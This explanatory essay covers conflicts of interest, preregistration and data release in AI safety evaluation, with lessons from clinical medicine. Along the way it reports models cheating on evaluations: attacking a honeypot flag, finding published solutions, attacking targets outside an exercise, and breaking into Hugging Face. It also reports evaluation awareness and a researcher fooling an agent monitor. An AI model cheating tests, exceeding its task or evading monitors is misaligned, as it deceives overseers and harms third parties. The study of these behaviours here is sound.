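# Conflict-of-interest disclosure, preregistration and data release in AI safety publishing

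## Why AI safety findings need credibility practices, and what medicine offers

In AI safety research, a safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can or does behave dangerously, or whether the safeguards around it hold. Many of the published results come from parties with a stake in the outcome: companies that sell the models, evaluators who depend on those companies for access or on donors for money, and campaign groups. Clinical medicine faced the same problem when drug companies ran the trials of their own drugs. It responded by having authors disclose their interests, register a study's plan before running it, and release the data afterwards.

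A recent case shows why a reader might want all of this from an AI developer. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra along with a long safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). One test in the report concerned cheating. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. It then planted a second flag in the surrounding test machinery as a honeypot. This flag was easier to reach than the real one and plainly outside the task. At maximum reasoning effort the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot 55.4% of the time. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly 1.3% of the time. OpenAI had good reason to want Astra to leave the honeypot alone, because in July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform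 for sharing AI models, while working on difficult ExploitGym problems.

The result may well be right, but readers cannot tell from the card alone how many other cheating tests OpenAI ran and left out, whether it defined a "substantial" attack before it saw the scores, or what Astra did in the runs behind the percentage. They also need to know how close the training was to the test, because a model trained on something very similar can pass without being more trustworthy. OpenAI clarified this only in a revision of 9 September, six days after launch. It stated, without evidence that readers can check, that it had built no honeypot exercises to target the test, although it did penalise cheating on other tasks during training.

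Outside testing of the same model produced less favorable results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for instance by inserting malicious code into simulated open-source projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500. To its credit, OpenAI published these findings in the card, but it left them out of its *Safety overview* (2026), the seven-point launch-day summary where it called Astra "better aligned" than its predecessor. AISI's figures don't contradict that claim, because they include no comparison with the older model, but someone who read only the summary would get a more favorable impression of Astra.

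### Where AI safety findings appear

The Astra report is a system card (some developers say model card or model report), the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, covers hacking skill, alignment (roughly, whether the model acts as its developer intends) and the model's welfare. The developer picks the tests, writes the text and can change it later. Anthropic corrected its account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research, to match the group's latest report, and OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark after finding a misconfigured test. Each company recorded its changes in a public log.

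Company blogs carry shorter versions of safety findings. In its launch post for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic described Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as "low" and referred readers to the system card for the assessment. It inferred a similar level for Fable 5 because the two products share an underlying model.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), a position paper, concedes that developers have an incentive to look good and may disclose selectively in documents like these. It also discusses concerns about "safetywashing", in which a company reports formal metrics that do little for actual safety. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) goes much further, claiming that self-evaluation cannot ensure safety at all, because developers design tests to confirm that a product is ready for launch rather than to find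 as many failures as possible. It bases this claim on incentives and the history of aviation, drugs and auditing. The Astra case only partly fits this argument, because OpenAI's launch-day summary included the unflattering finding that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

Evaluators outside the developers publish too, mostly on their own websites. They include government bodies such as AISI, nonprofits such as METR, and security firms with products to sell. Academics and evaluators also post preprints, which are papers put online without waiting for peer review. Only a minority of safety findings pass through a peer-reviewed journal or conference. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that even peer review currently requires too little. (NeurIPS is one of the main machine-learning conferences.)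 The paper describes an "evidential inversion", meaning that the more a safety claim matters, the less material its authors tend to release. For an ordinary image-recognition result, a reader can usually get the code, the model and the test set. For a claim that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts, authors often withhold the prompts and the instructions to the raters. For a claim that outside testers found no dangerous help with weapons "above threshold", they almost never publish the protocol or the reasons for setting the threshold where they did. This is a position paper, and its table of typical gaps is not a systematic count, but the honeypot test fits the pattern it describes.

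### What each practice tells a reader

A conflict of interest is a tie, financial or other, that could influence how someone designs, runs or reports a study, whether or not it did. Having one is not evidence of wrongdoing, though people often hear the term as an accusation. For example, Gray Swan, which develops tools for attacking AI systems in tests, worked with OpenAI on some of the robustness tests in the Astra card. Gray Swan also runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results launched in December 2026, in which a later OpenAI model cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Its work with OpenAI is a conflict of interest under this definition. There is no sign that the relationship changed the numbers, and Gray Swan posts an independence policy alongside them.

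In a publication's disclosure statement, authors report their funding, affiliations and other relevant interests, but they can leave things out. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a 2024 article that urged policymakers to demand strong evidence before committing to AI regulation. Five of the article's seventeen authors had unlisted company ties, including one who was Meta's vice president of AI research. A note added in October 2024 acknowledged "unlisted affiliations" but did not name them.

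Knowing who funded a study does not reveal what else the researchers tried. Selective reporting means publishing some runs, outcomes or studies and leaving out others because of what they showed. It rarely involves an intent to deceive. Every study requires defensible choices, such as how to word a prompt or when to discard a garbled answer, and a researcher can vary them until a wanted result appears. Methodologists call these choices researcher degrees of freedom. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests of effects that do not exist, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Publishing only a test that gave a false alarm makes it look like a real finding. A related fault is outcome switching, in which researchers report a different main outcome or threshold from the one they had fixed, without saying so.

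Preregistration is the remedy for both. Researchers deposit a time-stamped plan of their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they collect the data. The plan separates confirmatory analysis, which runs tests fixed in advance, from exploratory analysis, which looks through the data for patterns. Exploration is legitimate and often produces the interesting ideas. Vaccaro (2026) explains in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that exploratory results are hypotheses for the next study, and that the usual statistical tests apply only to the confirmatory part. In a stricter version, the registered report, a journal reviews the plan and accepts the paper before any results exist.

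Data release means publishing the material behind the summary figures. For an AI evaluation, this is chiefly the prompts, the code and the transcripts, which are full records of each test run, including the prompts, the model's outputs and its use of tools. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) shows how much a summary figure can leave out. Working for the security firm Dreadnode, Kouremetis ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three different prompts and audited 1,518 records one by one. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average. They had cheated in 37.1% of those passes, for example by finding a published solution online, so the success rate without cheating was 26.1%. Dreadnode has a commercial interest in AI security, but AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

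Readers learn from a disclosure statement who wanted which result, from a registered plan what the researchers set out to test, and from transcripts what the model did. A good answer to one of these questions does not help much with the others. OpenAI's interest in the honeypot result is obvious from its name on the cover, so a disclosure statement would add little. A plan dated before the runs would show whether OpenAI had defined a "substantial" attack in advance. OpenAI reports that Astra often reasoned during this test about whether the task was intentionally impossible. Transcripts would help outsiders answer the harder question of how often such suspicions came before good behaviour.

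### How medicine arrived at its rules

Medicine adopted these practices one at a time, over more than thirty years.

- **1984:** The *New England Journal of Medicine* began asking authors to disclose financial ties to companies whose products figured in their papers. Other journals wrote rules of their own, and in 2009 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) introduced a common disclosure form.
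- **2000:** The US National Institutes of Health launched ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry that now holds over half a million entries.
- **2004:** In June New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that it had concealed unfavourable trials of an antidepressant in children. In September the ICMJE, whose members include the editors of *The Lancet* and *JAMA*, announced that their journals would refuse any trial that its investigators had not registered before enrolling the first patient. The rule covered trials that began enrolment after 1 July 2005.
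- **2007:** The US Congress turned registration into law. Sponsors of most drug and device trials beyond the earliest phase had to register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. For approved products they also had to post summary results, generally within a year of completion.
- **2018:** ICMJE journals began requiring a data-sharing statement in every report of a clinical trial. Authors must state whether they will share patient-level data, and "no" is an acceptable answer.

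Researchers have since found that company-funded trials favour the sponsor's product more often than other trials do, and that large trials reported benefits less often once registration became routine. Many sponsors still post their results late. The 2004 decision put pressure on drug companies because they needed papers in those journals to get doctors to prescribe their drugs, but an AI developer can publish on its own website without an editor's consent.

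### How a model evaluation differs from a drug trial

The most obvious difference between drug trials and AI experiments is cost. A drug trial takes years and a lot of money, so nobody can quietly run it ten times and register the best version. Vaccaro notes that another trial with an AI model takes seconds and costs cents. (Running an agent for hours on a hacking task costs more, but still far less than a patient in a drug trial.) To show what this allows, she tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number sway an estimate, in 2,430 configurations. Depending on the configuration, the models showed strong anchoring, none at all or the reverse. A researcher could run every configuration, register the one with the most pleasing result and then run it again to "confirm" it. Low cost also helps honest critics, who can repeat a study in an afternoon if they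 have the prompts and the model.

An AI model may not be available for long. A drug remains the same molecule for decades, so a ten-year-old trial still applies to the drug sold today. Gray Swan's report on GPT-6.2 Astra is dated 17 November 2026, 75 days after the release of GPT-6 Astra. Peer review alone can take longer than that. A model can also change while keeping the same name. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch.

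A drug company controls the supply of an unapproved drug, but any hospital can study the drug once it is on the market. An AI developer keeps control of access even after release, because paying customers can send prompts to a commercial model but cannot inspect its internals or switch off its safeguards. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and days instead of weeks for testing. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra for deception. Because the time was so short and the model often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence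 either way.

AI companies can offer outside evaluators better terms. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR nonpublic information for its *Frontier Risk Report* and let it publish without their approval. But such arrangements are often voluntary, and *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to them will create meaningful oversight.

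Some AI safety results are also dangerous to publish. Medical researchers withhold patient data mainly to protect privacy, and they can often solve the problem by removing identifying details. If a test measures whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, the questions and correct answers are the dangerous part, and the evidence is lost if they are removed. Evaluators also have a more ordinary reason for secrecy. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they do not end up in the next model's training data.

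Finally, before selling a new drug in the United States, a drug company must submit its trial data to the Food and Drug Administration, whose reviewers can reanalyse them patient by patient. A journal article is a public extract from a file that the regulator has already seen in full. No licensing authority receives such a file for an AI model. OpenAI published the Astra card on the day it released the product, and when a developer leaves a test out of its card, there may be nobody outside the company who knows the test took place.

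## Listing the interests behind a finding

No regulator has complete records on an AI model, so readers have to judge a safety finding partly by who produced it. A list of interests helps, as long as it includes people who would gain from bad news as well as those who would gain from good news.

### A working procedure

The first step is to write the claim in one sentence and note who gains or loses if readers believe it. For a claim that a certain model cannot help hackers, this includes the model's developer, rival developers, firms that sell protection against hackers, and groups campaigning for or against regulation. The second step is to list everyone who could have shaped the study (the authors, their employers, the funders, whoever supplied the model, and any named reviewers) and check each for the seven kinds of interest in the table below. The last step is to ask what would have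 happened to each tie if the study had found the opposite. A developer that can end model access at any time has more influence than a funder whose grant the researchers have already spent.

| Interest | What to record | Results it could favour |
|---|---|---|
| Salary and equity | Employer; shares or options, including a spouse's | Reassuring ones about the employer's model, alarming ones about a rival's |
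| Grants and contracts | Payer, amount, whether a renewal is pending | Whatever the payer hopes to hear |
| Free computing credits | Supplier, rough value, how much of the work relies on them | Reassuring ones about the supplier |
| Early model access | Who grants it and who can end it | Reassuring ones about the supplier, or mild wording |
| Expected employment | Job applications, recent moves between organisations | Those a likely employer would welcome |
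| A funder's holdings | The donor's investments in AI developers | Reassuring ones about those developers, alarming ones about rivals |
| Mission or fundraising | The stated cause and current appeals | Alarming ones for a group that warns of a risk, reassuring ones for a group that opposes regulation |

Medical and scientific journals limit how many years back authors must report their interests. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, applied the limits of three leading publishers: three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*. Five years is a sensible default for AI too, except for shares, which matter for as long as someone owns them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also counted money from one technology company when the paper concerned another company's platform, since a finding about one can affect them all.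 They compared the CVs of academic editors with published funding statements and companies' lists of awards, and found that these public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. A blank in a list of interests therefore means only that none were found, and it is worth reading CVs as well as public records.

### An example of each kind

Salary is the easiest interest to spot, because the people who write a developer's system card work for the developer. Equity is harder to spot, since it can outlast a job or belong to a spouse. On its biographical page *Holden Karnofsky*, the evaluator METR disclosed that Karnofsky, a prominent figure in AI safety funding, was married to Anthropic's president and through her had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on the most advanced AI hold shares in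 the companies that build it.

Apollo Research does evaluations under contract and generally charges developers a market rate, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, takes no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These are good rules, but a firm that hopes for repeat business still has a reason not to upset its customers.

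METR gets its money from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and has accepted no funding from AI companies. It does use what it calls "significant free tokens" from them. Tokens are the chunks of text by which developers bill the use of a model. The free tokens save METR money it would otherwise have to raise, so they belong on the list of interests.

Access to unreleased models is often worth more to an evaluator than money, because no donor can buy it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) observes that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing it. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the company controls the terms whether it invites an evaluator or pays one. All four of these critics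 belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and they have an interest of their own, because laws requiring independent evaluation would presumably increase demand for their expertise.

Funding statements rarely mention researchers' hopes of a future job. On its careers page, the evaluator METR offers base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", which suggests that it and the developers compete for the same people. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for staff who move between an auditor and a company it audits.

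A funder's own holdings can be one of the interests behind a finding. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021 and is the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have led to some of the donations METR has received.

An organisation's mission can also influence its findings. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, calls its *Frontier Risk Report* the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date. The risk report itself is more modest and says that METR did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. A group that raises money to warn about a danger has a reason to find one. But METR also told its supporters what AI agents could not yet do, such as hide a large unauthorised operation from an active company investigation.

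Developers can also have an interest in alarming results. Evidence that a model is dangerously good at hacking advertises how capable it is, and may encourage rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. A table of interests therefore needs a column for which result each interest favors, filled in separately for each claim.

### Evidence that interests go with results

The best evidence comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, collected papers that had each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. (Cochrane is a non-profit network that reviews medical evidence.) The review included 75 such papers, which according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* compared more than 8,000 trials. Lundh and colleagues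 combined the figures where they could:

| Outcome, sponsored against other studies | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 (1.17–1.37) | 25 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 (0.64–2.93) | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 (1.19–1.51) | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70–0.98) | 6 |

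A risk ratio of 1.27 means sponsored studies produced favourable results 27% more often than other studies. If half of the other studies favoured the product, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. The figure for harms is too imprecise to use. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on effectiveness as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

Lundh and colleagues also checked whether sponsored studies had weaker methods. They found no difference in how the studies assigned patients to treatments, how many patients they lost track of, or how selectively they reported outcomes. Sponsored studies did better on blinding (keeping patients or staff from knowing who got which treatment). A reader who graded only the methods would therefore have missed the difference in results. The researchers concluded that there is an industry bias that standard checks cannot explain.

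Some of the gap may have an innocent cause, since companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, a plan for a review in surgery, lists 11 earlier studies, of which five found a link between sponsorship and positive outcomes and six did not. The six include the only two studies that had searched for trials systematically.

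Concern about company funding of AI research drew attention in 2020, when Abdalla and Abdalla published *The Grey Hoodie Project*, which compared it with the tobacco industry's funding of health research. Casper and colleagues reproduce its main points. A large majority of the computer science academics it covered had at some point worked for a big technology company or received money from one. Abdalla and Abdalla asked readers to imagine a major health policy conference where tobacco companies had funded many of the speakers. The comparison is a good reason to look for bias, but it does not show that any AI result is wrong. It is also an imperfect fit for AI safety, because tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, while AI developers regularly publish evidence that theirs might be.

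Later researchers have counted the ties more systematically. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. At least one author had a company affiliation on 27.65% of the papers, and on more than a third of those from 2024. The share was 35% at EMNLP, one of the field's top conferences, and 18% at workshops. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) traces funding instead of affiliation and finds that industry's presence in AI research grew from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020.

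These figures measure exposure, the share of papers in which an interest could have had an effect. Bosten and Kleinberg count every company affiliation as a conflict and do not compare the papers' findings. Their method also misses academics with shares, grants or free credits, so exposure is probably higher. Measuring bias would require checking whether researchers with and without ties get different answers to the same question.

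Such comparisons are rare in AI, but there is one from medical imaging. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* pools studies of software that looks for broken bones in scans. The software found 94% of fractures in four industry-funded studies and 89% in 11 studies without industry funding. It correctly cleared 86% of scans without a fracture in the industry-funded studies and 90% in the others. The uncertainty ranges overlap on both measures. Even if the differences are real, the software in the industry-funded studies may just have flagged suspicious scans more readily, which finds more fractures but raises more false alarms.

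Nobody appears to have compared the AI safety findings of interested and independent parties. Medical researchers can make this comparison because most trials have declared funding sources and many test similar treatments in similar ways. Safety evaluations differ in their models, prompts and pass marks, and often in how much financial information they include. The closest study is *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which compared 186 reports that developers published at release with 248 later sources, mostly from third parties. Developers' reporting on matters such as bias was sparse and often superficial, while outsiders covered bias and harmful content more broadly. This shows that the two groups report on different things, but not that they would score the same model differently. For now, the case for discounting an interested party's safety result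 rests mainly on analogy with medicine.

### How an interest can act without fraud

The Cochrane reviewers listed several ways a sponsor can influence a study, from the framing of the question to "spin" in the conclusions, as Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) reports. None requires inventing data, and each has a counterpart in AI testing.

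Industry funding can influence research as early as the choice of question. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a study of research projects sponsored by the food industry, in which 40% were about lack of exercise as a cause of ill health and 10% were about highly processed food. Even if every project were sound, the overall picture would be lopsided. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found a similar pattern in social media research. Industry ties were unusually common in work on how people share misinformation and sparse in work on the dynamics of the platforms, though they could not show that the money caused this.

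The evidence on AI safety topics is weaker. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) sorted 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies focused increasingly on work done before a model's release. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation and medical use, so company incentives can't be the whole explanation for the low share. Strauss and colleagues work for the AI Disclosures Project, and their call for companies to open up more data suits its cause, so the same procedure requires listing that interest too.

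A sponsor can also choose a comparison that favours its product. Drug companies have often tested a product against a placebo, or against another dose of the same drug, and avoided competitors that might be better. AI developers compare a new model with older or rival ones, and the result depends on whether all the models were tested under the same conditions. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examines 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download. In eight, the developers reran the rival models under one set-up. In 22, they copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports, where the conditions may have been different.

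Testers' effort matters more in AI than in drug trials, because the result depends on elicitation: the prompting, tools, extra training and computing budget used to bring out what a model can do. A developer who hopes to show that a model cannot help with an attack has little reason to spend another month improving the prompts, while a security firm that sells protection against such attacks has good reason to. Small changes in the set-up can also change a result greatly. When AISI gave GPT-6 Astra more explicit instructions, the model almost stopped attacking outside targets. AISI reported both versions of the test, but a less careful tester might have run only one.

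The choice of when to stop testing can also affect a finding. Suppose a model misbehaves about once in every 200 runs. A company that stops after 100 runs has a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of seeing no misbehaviour, in which case it can honestly report a clean result. A campaign group that tests the same model for 1,000 runs has a 99% chance of seeing at least one incident, in which case it can honestly report that the model misbehaves. The remedy is for both to fix the number of runs beforehand and report it.

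The next stage is the wording of the finding. Seeing no failures in 100 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, so "we saw no failures in 100 runs" is accurate, but "the model does not do this" goes too far. An alarmed reader can make the opposite mistake and describe one failure in 1,000 runs as what the model "does". The Cochrane review found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies, which suggests that wording deserves a separate check.

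Finally, a company can decide not to publish. In February 2023 Microsoft launched the chatbot Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on the choices that had led to them. Other developers therefore missed the lesson, even though nobody had falsified anything.

### A hard case: safety donors, Anthropic and METR

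The ties between large safety donors, Anthropic and the evaluators of Anthropic's models are difficult to judge, even though most of them are public.

Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of work on AI risk. Its biggest donor is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Karnofsky co-founded the organisation and now works at Anthropic. Moskovitz has also invested in Anthropic, which named him and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt as participants when it announced the 2021 round that Tallinn led. The announcement does not establish what any of these investors owns today.

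METR has assessed Anthropic several times. METR's published list of supporters includes Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Coefficient Giving is not on the list, but the list ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds, whose donors a reader would have to look up separately. METR's confidentiality rules cover funding and relationships with AI labs, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026), so it may have ties it has not made public.

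Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to keep a list of relevant relationships, including close friends and former employers, and to update it at least once a year. The legal team can recommend an independent reviewer or take the person off the grant. Staff may not trade in companies on a restricted list. But these rules apply to the team, and the public summary does not mention the investments of the donor whose money the team gives away.

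It is unclear which way the donors' holdings would bias them. An investor in Anthropic might prefer a gentle evaluation, but the same person might fund evaluators because they worry that Anthropic will build something dangerous and want early warning if it does. There is no public evidence that any of these donors has tried to influence a METR finding.

METR's need for access is a more direct concern, and the best evidence for it is METR's own *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report explains that METR's work relies on strong relationships with the companies, and that this affected the project. METR let each company withdraw silently at any point before approving the release of its non-public information. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that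 was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions. Anyone might omit such a claim, but readers cannot check how METR decided which ones to omit.

METR says it still stands by its conclusions. It considers the companies' lack of a veto over the public report an improvement on some earlier arrangements. It also promises to disclose in its company assessments any conflict it cannot remove, and its candour about the pilot suggests that the promise is sincere. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes, who leads METR, conceded that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and said it was open to gifts from individual lab employees within limits. METR has tightened that rule and now refuses all donations made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction. The change will matter more if Anthropic's staff give away the billions they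 have talked about. Readers may want to check how METR's full conflict policy treats former employees and money that reaches METR through a foundation.

Apollo Research instead argues that evaluators should earn a fair fee for their work, as they do in more established industries. This makes them less dependent on a few wealthy donors but more dependent on their customers. Evaluators still need access under either approach.

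The list can then help readers interpret a particular finding. In a project separate from the risk assessment, which an Anthropic employee had initiated, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside the company testing the software that watches its AI agents for severe misbehaviour, and disabled or fooled it with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes. METR depends on Anthropic for access, which gives it a reason not to publish such a finding, but the finding also supports its case for outside evaluators, which is part of what it raises money for. Because these interests favour opposite choices, readers should not trust the result more or less because it came from METR, and have to judge it on the methods and records of the test.

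## Writing and reading a disclosure statement

A disclosure statement is the part of a list of interests that authors publish. The full list is a private worksheet for someone weighing a finding. Medical journals have spent decades working out what a disclosure statement should include, and an AI evaluator can adopt most of their conclusions.

### The fields of a good statement

The obvious model is the ICMJE's disclosure form, which has 13 questions. Authors answer the first by listing all support for the work itself since they began planning it, with no time limit. The other 12 cover the previous 36 months and include grants, consulting fees, patents, travel costs, shares and unpaid board seats. Each author fills in a separate copy and marks "none" where they have nothing to report.

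A disclosure statement should name the funder first. Authors name each payer on the ICMJE form, but they don't have to give amounts. An AI evaluator should give amounts too, because a donor who covers 5% of a project has much less influence than one who covers all of it. If a contract keeps the amount secret, the evaluator can give a rough share of the budget instead. A developer testing its own model can state that it paid for everything.

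The next field is the funder's role. ICMJE journals expect authors to explain the sponsor's role in designing the study, analysing the data and writing the report, and whether it restricted publication. Many authors write only "the funder had no role", which is fine if it is true of every stage. In a safety evaluation, readers most need to know who chose the danger to test for, who set the pass mark and who read the draft. If a developer asked for changes, the authors can report how many it requested and how many they made.

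A disclosure statement should have a line for each author's employment and equity, including authors with nothing to report. "Some authors hold shares in AI companies" is nearly useless, because readers can't tell whether those authors designed the test or drew the charts.

In-kind support means gifts other than money. In medicine these are mostly equipment, drugs and help with writing, while in AI they are free tokens, computing credits and time from a developer's engineers. Authors can value the AI gifts at list price.

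Access terms matter more in AI than in medicine, though medical journals also ask whether authors could see the full study data. Evaluators should state which version of the model they tested and for how long, whether the developer had switched off the model's safeguards, whether they could read the model's reasoning, and who could end the arrangement. Readers can then see how much the evaluators relied on the developer's goodwill and how thoroughly they could examine the model.

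Non-financial commitments are the hardest to define. The ICMJE form covers paid and unpaid leadership roles in advocacy groups. The journal *Science* also asks about political, religious or ideological beliefs that might interfere with unbiased publication. Nobody can check a belief, so a more workable rule for AI safety is to report public acts, such as advising a campaign group or signing a call to halt AI development.

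Finally, the statement needs to give its date and the period it covers. "The authors have no competing interests" could refer to this week or to the past five years.

### What machine-learning conferences ask for

The main machine-learning conferences ask for less. Since 2020, NeurIPS has required authors to declare a paper's funding and related financial interests outside it, but its instructions do not cover non-financial ties. The 2025 instructions for ICML and ICLR were looser still. ICML suggested that authors thank their funders in the acknowledgements. ICLR encouraged an ethics statement where relevant, and listed conflicts of interest and sponsorship among the topics it might cover.

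All three conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, and funding acknowledgements go only into the final version, so reviewers normally judge a paper without knowing who paid for it. Conferences also collect "conflicts of interest" before review, but these are mostly lists of colleagues and co-authors. Organisers use the lists to keep people from reviewing papers by those they are close to, and filling one in discloses nothing to readers.

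A system card or a blog post doesn't have to follow even these rules, so an evaluator who publishes online has to choose a standard. The ICMJE form with added lines for amounts and model access is a good choice.

### A specimen

Suppose a non-profit called Larkfield has tested whether Osprey 2, an unreleased model from a developer called Calder AI, can help a beginner break into a company network. Both organisations are invented. Larkfield's statement might read:

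> The Alder Foundation gave $240,000 for this study, about 80% of its cost. Larkfield paid the rest from general donations. The foundation approved the topic, took no part in the design or analysis, and did not see the results before publication. Its founder owns shares in Calder AI. Calder gave us free use of Osprey 2, worth about $35,000 at list price. We had the model for 12 working days with its safeguards off, but could not see its reasoning. Calder could end our access at any time. It read a draft to check for confidential material and asked for three cuts, and we made two of them. It could not veto publication. We hope to test its next model. R. Okafor worked for Calder until March 2025 and still owns shares in it. L. Brandt is an unpaid adviser to a group that campaigns for the licensing of AI models. T. Silva has nothing to declare. This statement covers the five years to 1 June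 2026, and all shares owned on that date.

Most evaluators would leave out the sentence "We hope to test its next model." It is easy to include, and it lets readers see why Larkfield might have softened its wording.

Readers can check a statement against the same fields to find gaps. One that lists grants but omits free model access may still be honest, since the authors may have answered only the journal's questions. Readers can also compare versions of a paper, because authors sometimes add a funder later.

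### FrontierMath: a funder named too late

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, introduced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch kept the problems unpublished so that models could not train on them. FrontierMath measures ability rather than safety, but people trusted it as they would an outside safety evaluation, because the company being tested did not seem to be involved.

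The best models at the time solved about 2% of the problems in Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2%, and it used the result in its marketing. Epoch only added a line to the FrontierMath paper around then, thanking OpenAI for its support in creating the benchmark. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions.

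Few people noticed until January 2025, when a contractor for Epoch complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that, according to the post, the mathematicians did not know of OpenAI's involvement even after the o3 announcement, and most had believed that only Epoch would use their work. Their confidentiality agreements covered only the problems themselves.

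Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said that the contract with OpenAI had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier (Fortune, 2025). He also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems, and that Epoch had a separate set, unseen by OpenAI, for checking results independently. But Epoch's lead mathematician wrote at about the same time that this set was still in development and that Epoch had not yet verified the 25% score.

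Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out who owned the data and who could see it, and commits the group to telling future contributors about industry funding before they take part. A footnote adds that the investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot version.

There is no evidence that OpenAI cheated. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10% of the problems, but OpenAI had changed the model since December and Epoch used a different selection of problems. With earlier disclosure, the score would have been the same, but the mathematicians could have decided whether to work on a project funded by OpenAI, and readers would have known in December that the record-holder had paid for the test. OpenAI only had to leave the secrecy clause out of the contract to make this possible.

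### A policy article with missing affiliations

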